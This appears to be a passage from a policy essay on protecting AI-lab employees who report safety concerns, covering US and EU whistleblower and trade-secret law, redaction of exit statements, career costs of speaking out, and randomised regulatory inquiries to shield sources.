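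The *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (2025), a U.S. Senate bill, would close much of that gap. Senator Chuck Grassley introduced it on 15 May 2025 with five co-sponsors from both parties, and the Senate referred it to its health, education and labour committee. It would protect current and former employees who report a "substantial and specific" danger to the Attorney General, a regulator, a law enforcement agency or any member of Congress.

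Gitau, Sayidali and colleagues (2026) describe weaknesses in the bill in *The AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, a paper for AIWI and the Center for AI Risk Management & Alignment (CARMA), a think tank. The bill protects a report of danger only if the company has failed to "appropriately respond", but does not define an appropriate response. A developer that had only sent the researcher a polite email could argue that it had responded appropriately. The only legal violations the bill covers are federal, so breaking SB 53 would not count by itself.

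It contains nothing about going public. Gitau and colleagues propose protecting public disclosure in three situations:

- The person has reported inside or outside the company, and nobody has taken adequate action within a reasonable period.
- They reasonably believe there is an imminent and serious danger to public safety or health.
- They reasonably believe that reporting would be futile, or would lead to retaliation or the concealment of evidence.

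The protection would not cover classified information. The proposal resembles Article 15, but the first situation is looser in two ways. It allows someone to go public after telling only the company, so the public might hear about the problem before a regulator with the power to demand records does. And a "reasonable period" has no fixed length, so the researcher could not know when it had ended until a court ruled. A drafter should require a report to a regulator first and set a number of days.

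In June 2026, Grassley and Senator Chris Coons offered nearly identical protections as an amendment to the annual defence bill, which Congress treats as essential. Sayidali and colleagues thought this gave the proposal its best chance of reaching a vote.

The Great American AI Act also contains whistleblower protections. *Obernolte unveils bipartisan AI framework* (Ripon Advance, 2026) reports that Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan released it on 4 June as a discussion draft, a stage before formal introduction. In July, Obernolte introduced a narrower bill drawn from it, the FRONTIER Act. *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House* (Baeza Garcia, 2026) describes that bill's main proposals as audits and transparency reports.

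*11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reported on 17 September that none of the 11 bills had reached the House floor. None of the federal whistleblower proposals appears to have become law by early December. The current Congress ends on 3 January 2027, and any bill it has not passed by then will have to start again. A stalled bill can still survive as an amendment to the defence act, so the act's final text is worth checking.

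### The order that AI employees asked for

In June 2024, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published the open letter "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence". They asked developers to create an anonymous process for staff to reach the company's board, regulators and an independent organisation with relevant expertise.

The signatories accepted that, once an adequate process existed, people should use it first. Until then, they wanted to remain free to take their concerns to the public. They also asked companies not to retaliate against anyone who published confidential information about risks after other processes had failed.

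That order applied to confidential information. The signatories wanted people to be free to criticise their employers openly at any time, as long as they protected trade secrets. A law should keep this distinction by saying explicitly that the waiting period applies only to information the person would otherwise have to keep secret. A law that made every departing employee wait three months before saying anything about the company would silence people who can lawfully speak publicly today.

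The letter's test for going public was also broader than Article 15's. Under the directive, the researcher has to consider what happened, or would probably happen, to her own report. The signatories asked whether an adequate process existed at all. By that test, American safety staff could argue that they are still free to go public, since no federal authority is clearly responsible for catastrophic AI risks.

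### A launch one week away

Requiring the researcher to go to the regulator first, and to the public only if that fails, works badly for her if the failure takes three months to establish. Article 15 lets her skip the wait if she reasonably believes that the breach may be an imminent danger. Her partial test results and the prompts that got past the safeguards give her much more than a suspicion. But the test was unfinished, so she can't be sure how much the model would help someone make a weapon.

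How the developer releases the model also affects her case. If it publishes the weights (the numbers that make up the trained model), anyone can copy them and the developer can't recall them, so "irreversible damage" is a natural description. If customers can reach the model only through the developer's servers, the developer can switch it off within hours. Some harm might happen before then, but the argument for skipping the regulator is weaker.

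A court would decide whether a departing employee was right only after she had spoken, and that uncertainty will keep some people quiet when they should speak. A looser exception would let people speak publicly when they shouldn't, because developers release models so often that somebody could nearly always point to an approaching launch. The exception should depend on how soon the harm could happen and whether anyone could reverse it, and a launch date alone should not be enough.

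For cases like hers, a short deadline would be better than a three-month wait or no wait at all. The exit form could ask whether the concern relates to a planned release and, if so, when the release is due. If the concern did relate to one, the regulator would have two working days to tell her whether it was taking the matter up. If the regulator didn't reply in that time, or replied that it had no power to intervene, she could publish her two-sentence claim about the broken promise, but not the test results or the prompts.

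A two-day deadline seems reasonable. SB 53 gives developers 24 hours to report an incident that poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. Within the two days, the regulator would only have to read the statement and decide whether to contact the developer before the launch, not settle the dispute. Anyone who reasonably believed that people could die within hours should still be free to speak at once.

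### An authority that replies and does nothing visible

Suppose instead that the launch has happened, and on the last day of its three months the authority writes to thank the researcher and say that it is looking into the matter. She has received feedback on time, but Article 15 depends on whether the authority took "appropriate action", which the directive does not define. Her protection if she went public would depend on what the authority wrote and what it had done.

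| What she hears by the deadline | Can she go public because the authority failed? |
|---|---|
| Nothing | Probably, unless the authority has been acting without telling her |
| "We are looking into it" | Unclear |
| "We have closed the case", with reasons | Only if closing it was not an appropriate response |
| "We have required the developer to finish the test" | Probably not |

The second row is especially risky for her because of how Article 15 is worded. She needs only reasonable grounds to believe that a danger is imminent or that the authority is unlikely to deal with the breach. But when an authority has missed its deadline, her protection depends on whether appropriate action "was taken". If she goes public honestly believing that nothing has happened, but inspectors had been examining the developer's test logs for a month, she may have lost her protection.

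She could fall back on the third condition and argue that the authority was unlikely to deal with the breach effectively. The directive requires reasons specific to the case, so general pessimism would not be enough, though it is common. Ganz and Koch cite an AIWI survey of frontier lab employees in which every respondent had little or no confidence that the government would understand their concerns and act on them.

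An authority has good reasons to say little. If it told the researcher that it was about to demand the test logs, and the developer found out, someone might delete them. Publicity at the wrong moment could have the same effect. But an authority that has done nothing can send the same letter, so she can't tell whether it is acting on her report.

A drafter can fix part of this by changing the test so that the law protects a departing employee who reasonably believes, *from what the regulator has told her*, that it has not taken appropriate action. A regulator that wanted her to wait would then have to give her a reason to. It could tell her that it had opened a case and would write again by a certain date, without describing the evidence or the next step.

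The law should also limit how often the authority can extend that date. Otherwise it could send the same letter every three months for years. After one extension, an independent reviewer with access to the file could confirm to her that real work was under way, as the Financial Regulators Complaints Commissioner has done for FCA whistleblowers. If the reviewer could not confirm this, she would be free to publish.

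## Keeping trade secrets and dangerous details out of public view

A researcher who is free to publish still has to decide how much of her statement the public should see. Some of it may reveal trade secrets, such as a training method or the plan for the next model. Some may help people cause harm, such as a prompt that gets past a model's safeguards. The rest, such as news of a cancelled test, may only embarrass the company.

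Who can agree to publication depends on who it would harm. A developer can choose to publish its own training method, but its consent does not justify publishing a prompt that could hurt strangers. Disclosing a cancelled test would hurt the developer's reputation, but that does not justify keeping its customers uninformed.

Confidential details also differ in how long they need protection. The plan for a model loses most of its value to rivals once the model is released, and a security weakness matters much less once the developer has fixed it, but a recipe for a pathogen stays dangerous.

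### Why a company might call an embarrassing fact a trade secret

Trade-secret law gives a company remedies, including court orders to stop publication, that it would not have if the information were merely embarrassing. It is also easy for a company to claim that information is a trade secret. The European Union's Trade Secrets Directive (*Directive (EU) 2016/943 of the European Parliament and of the Council*, 2016) defines a trade secret as information that is not generally known in the field, that has commercial value because it is secret, and that its holder has taken reasonable steps to protect.

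News of a cancelled test easily meets the first and last requirements. A developer's lawyer could argue that it also has commercial value because it would drive customers away. The news ought to fail this requirement, since no rival could build anything with it, but the directive's preamble treats information as commercially valuable if revealing it would probably harm the holder's business or financial interests. The preamble also requires a legitimate interest in keeping the information confidential. A court might well find none in hiding a broken safety promise, but the researcher would have to publish before she knew the court's view.

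Lawyers can remove too much from a document without acting in bad faith. They rarely hear about it when they do, whereas removing too little may seriously harm the client. Outsiders can't correct an unnecessary cut because they would have to see the passage to know it was harmless.

### What trade-secret law lets a departing employee disclose

In the United States, the main protection is section 1833(b), which Congress added to the U.S. Code's *Economic espionage* provisions in 2016 through the Defend Trade Secrets Act. It gives people immunity under federal and state trade-secret law if they disclose a secret in confidence to a government official or a lawyer, "solely for the purpose of reporting or investigating a suspected violation of law". The immunity also covers secrets included in court filings made under seal. An employer that doesn't tell an employee about this immunity in their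 confidentiality agreement cannot claim exemplary damages or legal fees from that employee.

Courts took a while to apply the immunity. *Immunity Granted for First Time Under Defend Trade Secrets Act*, a note by the law firm Winston & Strawn, dates the first grant to March 2018. It went to a dismissed manager who had given company secrets to her own lawyer. Her case was about discrimination, so it is a weak guide to how a court would treat a safety report to a regulator.

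The immunity in section 1833(b) does not cover publication. If the researcher puts a training method in a public filing, the developer can sue her, even if the filing also exposes a crime. She is much less likely to go to prison, because the general offence of stealing trade secrets requires an intent to give an economic benefit to someone other than the owner, and a person warning the public normally has no such intent.

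The immunity may also not cover disclosures about a danger that breaks no law. The Institute for Law & AI points out that SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk leaves out cyberattacks that a person directs, however large. Suppose a developer has kept every promise in its safety framework, and an employee learns that its model would make criminals far better at shutting down hospitals. If he sends the Attorney General secret test data to prove it, he may not be reporting a violation of law.

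The wording creates two more problems for exit statements. An exit statement also explains why someone left, so a developer could argue that its purpose was not "solely" to report a violation. The researcher would be safer putting any secrets in a separate annex about the suspected breach. The officials must also be federal, state or local, so an American who sends secrets to the EU AI Office gets no immunity under this provision.

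European law is more generous. Article 5 of the Trade Secrets Directive requires courts to dismiss a company's claim if the person disclosed the secret to reveal "misconduct, wrongdoing or illegal activity" and acted to protect the general public interest. The misconduct need not be illegal, and the article does not limit who may receive the secret.

Critics thought this too uncertain to rely on. Greens/EFA, a group in the European Parliament, objected that whistleblowers would have to prove they had acted in the public interest, and that the exceptions would not automatically apply to national criminal laws. According to the European Federation of Journalists, Martin Jefflén, president of the union body Eurocadres, warned that such a general term was likely to end up in court. He called for EU-wide whistleblower protection instead.

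Article 21(7) of the EU's 2019 Whistleblower Directive makes it lawful to disclose a trade secret if the person disclosing it meets the directive's conditions, and lets them seek dismissal of a lawsuit on that basis.

| | US, section 1833(b) | EU, Article 5 of the Trade Secrets Directive | EU, Article 21(7) of the Whistleblower Directive |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the disclosure must be about | A suspected violation of law | Misconduct, wrongdoing or illegal activity | A breach of EU law in a covered area |
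| Who may receive the secret | A US official or a lawyer, in confidence; a court, under seal | Anyone | The company or an authority; the public, if the conditions for going public are met |
| What the person needs to show | That reporting or investigating was the only purpose | That they acted to protect the general public interest | Reasonable grounds to think the disclosure was necessary to reveal the breach |

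A researcher in Paris would have a good defence under either EU article for publicly disclosing that the test was cancelled, but probably none for also publishing the training method.

In Europe, a law requiring departing staff to describe dangers that break no law would also protect them when they did, because the EU's trade-secrets directive treats any disclosure that EU or national law requires or allows as lawful. An American state could not provide the same protection alone, because it cannot amend federal trade-secret law. Congress would have to extend section 1833(b) to exit statements.

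### What keeps a filed statement confidential

Once an authority holds the statement, anyone can ask for a copy under public-records law. The California Legislature's *SB-53 Artificial intelligence models* (2025) exempts safety employees' reports from such requests. The Legislature justified the exemption by saying that these reports might contain information that could threaten public safety or compromise the response to an incident, but it did not mention the developers' commercial interests.

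The exemption applies only to reports that "covered employees" make under SB 53's whistleblower chapter, so it may not cover statements from people outside the safety team or people who have already left. A drafter should explicitly exempt exit statements.

US federal agencies can use Exemption 4 of the Freedom of Information Act to withhold trade secrets and confidential commercial information. The Department of Justice's *Exemption 4 after the Supreme Court's Ruling* explains that, until 2019, agencies that had required companies to hand over information usually had to show that releasing it would cause substantial competitive harm. The Supreme Court removed that requirement in a case over a South Dakota newspaper publisher's request for the yearly takings of each shop in the food-stamp programme. The trial court had found the claims of harm speculative and ordered the release, but the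 Supreme Court ruled it was enough that the shops customarily kept the figures private and had given them to the government under an assurance of privacy.

Developers keep almost everything about their internal tests private, so the exemption now does little to distinguish commercial secrets from embarrassing facts. How it applies to a departing employee is less certain. *Exemption 4*, a set of training slides by Pollack, Quintero and McCall (2024), explains that "person" includes any individual. But the employee would be submitting her former employer's information, and the test depends on how the owner treats it.

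An agency can design its form to avoid much of this uncertainty. According to the Department of Justice, information normally loses its confidential character if the agency gave notice that it would publish the information. The form could therefore have one box marked for publication and another with a written promise of secrecy.

Article 78 of the EU AI Act requires the Commission, national authorities and everyone else involved in applying the Act to keep information confidential. This protects trade secrets and source code, as well as public security and the integrity of investigations, so an authority can protect a dangerous prompt even if it has no commercial value. The trade-secret protection does not apply in the cases listed in Article 5 of the Trade Secrets Directive, which include revealing misconduct. A developer therefore can't rely on trade secrecy alone to stop the AI Office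 from disclosing a broken promise.

Article 78 also requires authorities to delete data they no longer need, which is sensible for the prompts. But a regulator may want to re-read a nil statement years later, after a scandal, so an exit-statement law should set a minimum period for keeping the statements. Five years would be a reasonable starting point, since SB 53 requires developers to keep the unredacted versions of their own published documents for that long.

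### How a confidential statement can still get out

The most ordinary way for confidential details to spread beyond a regulator is lawful sharing. California's Attorney General need only "strongly consider" the risks to trade secrets, public safety and security before passing an employee's report to other parts of the state government or to the federal government. SB 53 limits access to developers' reports on their internal use of models to officials with a specific need to know. It sets no such limit for employees' reports, though these could easily contain more sensitive details. In the EU, the Commission and member states may exchange confidential information with foreign regulators that have agreed to protect it.

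Disclosure is harder to control in lawsuits and investigations, because an accused company has a right to defend itself. Under the Whistleblower Directive, an authority may reveal who made a report if the law requires it for an investigation or a court case. It normally has to warn the whistleblower first and explain why in writing.

The EU's July 2026 amendments to the AI Act raise the same issue. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026) gives companies access to the AI Office's file when the Office is considering a finding against them over certain AI systems, mainly those built on their own general-purpose models. This access excludes confidential information, but the Office may disclose whatever it needs to prove an infringement. If the researcher's test results are the only proof, the Office may have to choose between protecting her confidentiality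 and pursuing its case.

Courts can limit who reads sensitive documents. Oxford Law Blogs (2025) describes "confidentiality rings" in European competition law, which restrict access to a small group. In a trade-secret case, the group must include at least one person from each side. Such a ring keeps the developer's secrets from its rivals, but someone on the developer's side can still read the researcher's statement.

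A regulator that collected every departing employee's working prompts might leak them, and it would be a valuable target for thieves. It could reduce both risks by not taking copies. Article 78 already lets police and immigration authorities that build high-risk AI systems keep the technical documents on their own premises, where inspectors with security clearance can read them. The researcher could likewise write down where the prompts are stored, and an inspector could read them at the developer's office. But the developer might delete them before the inspector arrived, so a regulator that expects this should take a copy.

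### Sorting a statement sentence by sentence

The AI Act already divides some information by reader. Margoni and King (2026) describe its Article 53 as a tiered system, in which developers of general-purpose models prepare technical documentation for the authorities and a summary of the training data for the public. An exit statement has to be divided more finely, because one sentence can contain both an accusation and a secret.

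Suppose the researcher writes six sentences on 1 March, a week before a launch that the company has already announced.

| What she wrote | Decision | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| 1. The company's published safety policy promises a full biological-weapons test before every launch. | Publish | Anyone can already read the policy. |
| 2. On 24 February my managers stopped the test for the 8 March launch after 12 of its 30 tasks. | Publish | This embarrasses the company but helps neither a rival nor an attacker. |
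| 3. The results were worrying, because in five tasks the model gave usable help with a laboratory step, which I name here. | Redact everything after "worrying" | The rest tells an attacker what to ask the model. |
| 4. The prompt in the annex gets past the safeguards almost every time. | Regulator only | The prompt is a working method, and the sentence reveals that one exists. |
| 5. My managers said they needed the team for the next model, which uses a training method I describe here and is due in June. | Redact everything after "next model" | A rival could use the rest, and readers don't need it to judge the broken promise. |
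| 6. Two colleagues, named in the annex, objected with me, and our manager answered that nobody reads the policy. | Regulator only | The colleagues never agreed to appear, and so few people heard the remark that quoting it would identify them. |

The public would then read this:

> The company's published safety policy promises a full biological-weapons test before every launch. On 24 February my managers stopped the test for the 8 March launch after 12 of its 30 tasks. The results were worrying (rest removed: public safety). (Sentence removed: public safety.) My managers said they needed the team for the next model (rest removed: trade secret). (Sentence removed: privacy of other people.)

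The developer would probably object most strongly to sentence 2, arguing that the number of tasks reveals how it tests its models. That argument is weak because nobody could copy a test from the number 30. If a court accepted it, the regulator could remove the numbers and keep the rest.

Sentence 3 is the most difficult. If "worrying" is removed, readers might assume that the managers stopped because the model was doing well. If the word stays, with a public-safety label beside it, some readers will guess that the model can help with a biological weapon, and a few may try to use it that way, though they can't before the launch. If the model were already on sale, the regulator should hold back the whole sentence until the developer had fixed the safeguards.

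A newspaper would most like to print the manager's remark in sentence 6. The remark would embarrass the company, but the only reason to withhold it is that publication would expose the two colleagues. If both agreed, the regulator should publish it without their names.

### Who should make the cuts

The researcher can sort her own statement into public and confidential parts the fastest, and she knows the material. But she may not know whether rivals already use the training method, or how much the laboratory step would help a stranger. She will cut too much if she is frightened and too little if she is angry. She is also the person the developer would sue over a mistake.

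The developer knows its secrets best but also has the strongest reason to overstate them. Under SB 53, a developer that redacts its own safety documents must describe and justify each redaction as far as secrecy allows. Letting the company choose the redactions makes some sense when it wrote the document, but when a departing employee's statement accuses the company, this would let the company edit the accusation and see the full statement.

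That leaves the regulator, which has no sales to protect but has its own reasons to remove too much from a statement. Federal employees can commit a crime by knowingly disclosing trade secrets that law or agency policy requires them to withhold, according to the Department of Justice's *Protection Of Government Property*, but they don't risk prison for withholding harmless text. The regulator may also lack the expertise to recognise a dangerous detail, or want to hide a statement showing that it ignored an earlier warning.

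The regulator is still the best choice to decide what to cut, as long as others can correct it. The researcher could propose cuts when she files her statement. The regulator could then show the developer only the text it meant to publish, and give it one working day to object to particular words, with reasons. The statute should protect officials who publish in good faith, and penalise a developer that knowingly calls something a trade secret when it isn't. An outside expert bound by secrecy should check anything about weapons or security.

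### What a redacted text can still tell readers

Readers of the short version learn which promise the company allegedly broke, when, and how much of the test remained. They can also see that the regulator has more information and why it withheld each passage. A passage removed for "public safety" should worry them more than one removed as a "trade secret", and they couldn't tell the two apart if every cut had the same black bar.

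A recent case shows that people can act on a warning that omits the dangerous details. In a joint statement with OpenAI on 5 December 2026, Anthropic (2026) disclosed that researchers at the two companies had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They had first reported these to the US government and consulted it on what to disclose. Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI and Anthropic say cryptography flaws 'have always existed'* that the companies would not publish their methods. In the statement, however, they did explain which newer standards were unaffected, that the public faced no immediate threat, and what organisations should do next.

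The days before it went less well. The government had referred to the discoveries in an announcement on 2 December, and *The world is not ending* (Caputo, Pantazi and Kay, 2026) described a week of conflicting warnings that rattled markets. People who know that something is wrong, but not what or how badly, tend to guess the rest.

Anthropic and OpenAI also wanted people to act on their warning, but a developer accused of cutting a test short would not, so the regulator would have to supply the context itself. For the researcher's statement, one added line would probably be enough to explain that her concern is about a model not yet on sale and that customers using the current one don't need to do anything.

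## What each route costs the person who leaves

Redaction can keep a dangerous prompt out of a public statement, but it rarely hides the author. Safety teams are small, so if a regulator publishes a statement in April, anyone who knows who left in March can probably guess who wrote it. A researcher who files publicly has to assume that her next employer will read her statement.

### Directors who resign in protest

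Of the groups whose careers researchers have followed after a public exit, company directors are the closest to AI safety staff. Cassandra Marshall found that directors who resigned in protest had a net loss of 85% in board seats over the next five years. Eckstein and Granov, who report this finding in *The Sound of Silence in Corporate Director Resignations*, argue that other companies come to see these directors as troublemakers.

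The 85% probably overstates the harm to directors from speaking out. Protest resignations tend to happen at troubled companies, and other research that Eckstein and Granov cite found that directors also lose seats after a financial fraud at their company. The fairest comparison would be with directors who quietly left equally troubled companies. Some of the protesters may also have no longer wanted to serve on boards.

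Very few directors take the risk. Eckstein and Granov reviewed more than 54,000 Form 8-K disclosures by large US companies from 2016 to 2024. Companies attributed only four of the 3,825 director resignations in them to a disagreement, and disputes of this kind had often become public before the director left. Most of the other directors surely left for ordinary reasons, but not all. When Peter Thiel left Meta's board in 2022, the company's filing mentioned no disagreement, but news reports later described his objections to Meta's metaverse strategy.

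Dissent seems to harm a person less before a resignation than during one. *Reputation Concerns of Independent Directors* (Jiang, Wan and Zhao) examines votes by independent directors of Chinese public companies from 2004 to 2012, and finds that those who dissented went on to gain more directorships elsewhere. Chinese boards may be a poor guide to Californian AI companies. Even so, a researcher might do well to object in writing while still employed, so that her exit statement can refer to a dispute her managers already know about.

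### Employees who expose fraud

The best-known figure on employees comes from Alexander Dyck, Adair Morse and Luigi Zingales, who studied how corporate frauds came to light. Of the 17 named employees who had exposed a fraud, 82% lost their jobs, quit under duress or had their responsibilities significantly changed. More than a third of the employee whistleblowers in the study had hidden their identity, so these 17 were presumably the people who thought they had the least to lose by being named.

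*Cash-for-information whistleblower programs* (Dey, Heese and Pérez-Cavazos, 2021), a much larger study, found milder effects. It followed up to 1,168 people who had sued under the False Claims Act, a US law that lets individuals sue companies for defrauding the government and keep part of the money recovered. Whistleblowers said their companies fired them in more than a third of cases and did not retaliate in only 21%. But among 89 whose careers the researchers could trace on a networking site, the average person found work within about a year, and 52% moved to a job at least as good as the old one.

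The study estimated the long-term loss of income at about 8.6%, or $6,500 a year. That figure is a weak guide for AI staff because it relies on the median income of the neighbourhood where each whistleblower lived. A researcher earning several hundred thousand dollars could lose half her pay without moving, and this method would not detect the loss. The whistleblowers could also expect an average reward of about $140,000, which more than made up for the lost income, but there is no reward for an exit statement.

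A more worrying finding for a specialist is that 42% of the 89 were working in a different industry an average of eight years after the lawsuit. An accountant can do the same work at a hospital or a bank, but someone whose skill is testing frontier models has very few places to use it outside AI.

Beri and Baker (2026), in *Insights for an AI Whistleblower Office From 30 Case Studies*, drew a random sample from public lists of notable whistleblowers. Speaking out harmed the careers of 43–57% of them and helped those of 17–30%, with the ranges reflecting cases where the sources were unclear. Everyone in the sample had succeeded in drawing attention to the problem, so the figures leave out people who took the same risk but drew no attention.

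At least 77% of those 30 people spoke up while they still worked for the organisation. Someone who makes an exit statement has already resigned, so the company can't fire her, but it can still give her a bad reference, sue her or interfere with her shares, and other companies can decline to hire her.

### Where AI researchers went next

Thirteen people from OpenAI and Google DeepMind signed the "Right to Warn" letter of June 2024, seven of them by name. AIWI's *Right to Warn & Daniel Kokotajlo* describes what those seven did afterwards.

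| Signatory | Position when the letter appeared | Later work |
|---|---|---|
| Daniel Kokotajlo | Had left OpenAI | Runs the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group |
| Jacob Hilton | Had left OpenAI | Runs the Alignment Research Center |
| William Saunders | Had left OpenAI | Works at Anthropic |
| Daniel Ziegler | Had left OpenAI in 2021 | Works at Anthropic |
| Carroll Wainwright | Left OpenAI that month | Has a technical job at an undisclosed organisation |
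| Ramana Kumar | Had left Google DeepMind | Leads an open-source software project |
| Neel Nanda | Worked at Google DeepMind | Still there, leading a research team |

Public criticism didn't end these careers, and at least five of the seven named signatories still work in AI safety. But the other six signatories stayed anonymous, including all four who still worked at OpenAI. Nanda was the only one who gave his name while employed by either company.

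Saunders and Ziegler also joined a competitor of the company they had criticised, and Anthropic had less reason than most to mind their views on OpenAI. Someone who accuses the whole industry of recklessness, as Jacob Coxon did in 2026, can't count on a rival to be as tolerant. The letter's main demand was also for the right to speak, and a hiring manager might be more nervous about an applicant who had accused named managers of stopping a particular test.

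Some evidence suggests that people in the industry fear for their reputations well before that point. *AI Workers Are Staying Silent on Safety in Meetings* (Mousicos, 2026) reports a survey in which AI workers kept safety concerns to themselves in meetings because they feared for their reputations. "AI workers" is a loose category, so the result may not hold for safety staff at frontier developers. A survey that AIWI designed with Coventry University targets them more directly, asking staff at six developers what stops them from speaking up.

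### Shares, visas and a small job market

Frontier developers pay much of their staff's income in shares or similar instruments. Gitau and colleagues cite self-reported figures for engineers at Anthropic, whose median total pay is about $557,000 a year, 44–57% of it in equity. A typical engineer would therefore earn about $245,000 to $317,000 a year in equity. This equity vests (becomes the employee's own) in instalments, and holders can sell it only at certain times.

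Someone who resigns normally gives up her unvested shares, whatever she says in her exit statement. The statement puts at risk the equity she has earned but can't yet sell. If the researcher in the invented case earned $280,000 a year in shares for three years and has sold none, she has $840,000 in a company she is about to accuse. A contract that let the company cancel those shares or exclude her from the next sale would give it control over most of her savings.

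A stock market listing would loosen that hold, because she could sell her shares to anyone once any initial ban on selling had ended. It would also give her a reason to delay her statement, because any shares she still held would lose value if the statement lowered the share price.

The timing is worse for the many staff at frontier developers who are in the United States on employer-sponsored visas. An employee who resigns may lose her right to stay unless she finds another sponsor, and US rules have generally allowed up to 60 days for that. Under a procedure modelled on the SEC's, her statement could become public about three weeks into her search. Every company she approached after that could read it before deciding whether to sponsor her.

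A departing safety employee has few other companies to apply to. Beri and Baker describe the AI industry as relatively tight-knit, and expect whistleblowers to face serious social consequences in it. If a company quietly rejects her application, she has nothing to take to court. She may never know whether it had read her statement or just preferred another candidate.

A contract can silence people even when a court would refuse to enforce it. Gitau and colleagues point out that an employee who is unsure of her rights, or can't face a dispute, may not report. The problem also affects current employees. Wilkins (2026), in *Google Staffers Say They're Being Silenced From Telling the Public the Truth*, reported growing frustration among Google DeepMind's London staff over legally binding limits on what they can say.

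### The OpenAI exit agreements

Kokotajlo spent two years on OpenAI's governance and safety teams. In April 2024 he announced his resignation on LessWrong, an online forum popular with AI safety researchers, without mentioning that he had refused to sign the company's exit agreement. On 11 May he disclosed the refusal in a comment on the same site, and added that the equity he stood to lose was about 85% of his family's net worth.

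Six days later Vox published an investigation by Kelsey Piper. The agreement permanently banned people who signed it from criticising OpenAI, and it also barred them from revealing the agreement's existence. According to AIWI, people who refused to sign appear to have risked losing their vested equity since 2017, but outsiders knew nothing about it until Kokotajlo spoke.

OpenAI contacted Kokotajlo within three hours of the article's publication. The next day its chief executive, Sam Altman, promised that the company would not cancel anyone's vested equity. Altman also said he had not known about the provision, though Vox later reported that senior leaders, including Altman, had signed off on it.

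OpenAI then removed the non-disparagement clause from its standard exit agreement and told former staff that it would release them from the old one, unless the company had also promised not to criticise them. Anthropic dropped similar terms from its severance agreements that summer and promised not to enforce the existing ones. AIWI cites one estimate that more than 500 people may have signed OpenAI's version. Only five have said publicly that the company released them, though the others may have been released too and seen no reason to announce it.

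The reforms depend on each company's goodwill. In its January 2026 index of AI companies' safety practices, the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit, gave Anthropic 10 out of 10 for stating that its agreements can't block safety whistleblowing. OpenAI and Google got 7. Meta, xAI and three Chinese developers got 0 because they had published no such assurance.

The secrecy is the most useful part of this story for anyone designing an exit statement. For seven years, nobody could learn anything from a former OpenAI employee's silence, because the agreement would have kept them silent whether or not they were worried. An exit form should therefore ask whether the company has requested a signature on anything that limits what the leaver can say, and what she would lose by refusing. The statute should also void any term that makes pay or equity depend on what she tells the regulator, because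 companies ask for these signatures when the leaver has the most money at stake and the least help.

### When an inquiry gives the source away

A confidential notice avoids many of these harms, since a company can't cancel shares over a statement it has never seen. But the company can still guess what the statement said. If the head of biological-weapons testing leaves on 1 March and the regulator asks for the records of biological-weapons tests two weeks later, the company can easily work out what she reported.

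If every departing employee has to file a statement, the company learns nothing from the fact that one of them filed, but the regulator's inquiry still reveals who raised the concern.

In a model by the economists Sylvain Chassang and Gerard Padró i Miquel, an authority uses a whistleblower's reports to decide when to intervene, and the wrongdoer can threaten to punish the whistleblower if the authority intervenes. If the authority always acts on a report and never acts without one, the wrongdoer can infer from any intervention that someone talked. They conclude that the authority may have to make its interventions depend less closely on the reports it receives, because otherwise whistleblowers may be too afraid to report at all.

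Suppose, as a hypothetical example, that 100 safety staff leave in a given period and 20 of them report a concern. If the regulator opens inquiries only after those 20 departures, the company knows that each inquiry followed a report. If the regulator also opens inquiries after a random 25% of the other 80 departures, or 20 more, the company can no longer tell which 20 of the 40 inquiries followed a report.

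| Share of the other 80 departures that lead to an inquiry | Total inquiries | Chance that an inquiry followed a report |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 20 | 100% |
| 10% | 28 | 71% |
| 25% | 40 | 50% |
| 50% | 60 | 33% |
| 100% | 100 | 20% |

The first few extra inquiries add the most cover per inquiry. The first eight cut the company's confidence from 100% to 71%, while the last 40 cut it only from 33% to 20%. Some cover would exist even without extra inquiries, because regulators also open inquiries after incidents or tips from current employees.

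The extra inquiries also make threats harder to sustain. Suppose a developer threatens to sue any former employee whose departure leads to an inquiry. Under the first rule, a developer whose threat silences everyone never has to carry it out, because without reports there are no inquiries. Under the 25% rule, 100 silent departures still lead to 25 inquiries, so the developer would have to sue 25 people who had said nothing or show that it had been bluffing. A leaver who expects a one-in-four chance of a lawsuit even if she keeps quiet also has less to gain from silence.

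### Making the cover convincing

Random inquiries protect nobody if the company can tell them apart from inquiries prompted by a report. The company will soon learn the difference if a report leads to an inspection and a random draw leads to a two-page letter. Random inquiries should also cover subjects the departing employee could have reported on. When a cybersecurity tester leaves with nothing to report, for example, the regulator should sometimes ask for cybersecurity test records, in the same detail as if the tester had complained about them.

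The regulator could also create uncertainty by ignoring some reports or waiting several months to act on them. Either would be bad for a researcher worried about a launch next week. Adding inquiries is better than dropping them, though it takes more staff and inconveniences developers that have done nothing wrong.

Even the 25% rule leaves a 50% suspicion, which is enough to spoil a reference, though not to win a lawsuit. In a small industry, rumours can cause much of the harm. The rule also puts 20 people who reported nothing under suspicion, and they never agreed to provide cover for anyone else. A ban on retaliation should therefore protect anyone the company suspects of reporting, whether or not they did. Otherwise a company could defend itself by showing that it had punished the wrong person.

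The regulator would need to adjust the percentages over time. If the system worked well and 40 leavers in 100 reported a concern, the 25% rule would add only 15 random inquiries to the 40 prompted by reports, and the chance that an inquiry followed a report would rise to 73%. To bring it back to 50%, the regulator would have to look into two-thirds of the departures without a report.

For the most senior safety posts, it would be simpler to open an inquiry after every departure. Heads of safety are the easiest people to identify, and there are few enough of them that a routine check each time one left would take few resources. The company would then expect an inquiry, so it would learn nothing new when one opened.

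### The burden on people who want to leave quietly

Many people leave for private reasons, such as an illness, a divorce or a manager they couldn't stand. They can ignore the regulator under a voluntary scheme, but under a universal duty they have to fill in a form, and a cautious person may want to pay a lawyer to read it first. They can avoid most of this burden if the form asks only about safety and not about their personal reasons for leaving.

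The duty to file is meant to protect frightened people, but it is harder on someone who has a concern and is too frightened to report it. Under a voluntary scheme, she can legally say nothing, which is her safest option. Once everyone has to file, she must either report the concern or sign a false nil statement that could be used against her after an accident.

One remedy would be a third box on the form for people who would rather not answer. The regulator would see who had ticked it, but the company would never find out. An official could then offer the person a conversation with an independent lawyer, and drop the matter if they declined. Some people with serious concerns would tick the box to avoid reporting them, so the regulator would lose information. But it would still learn more than it would from a false statement that they had no concerns, and they would not have had to lie.

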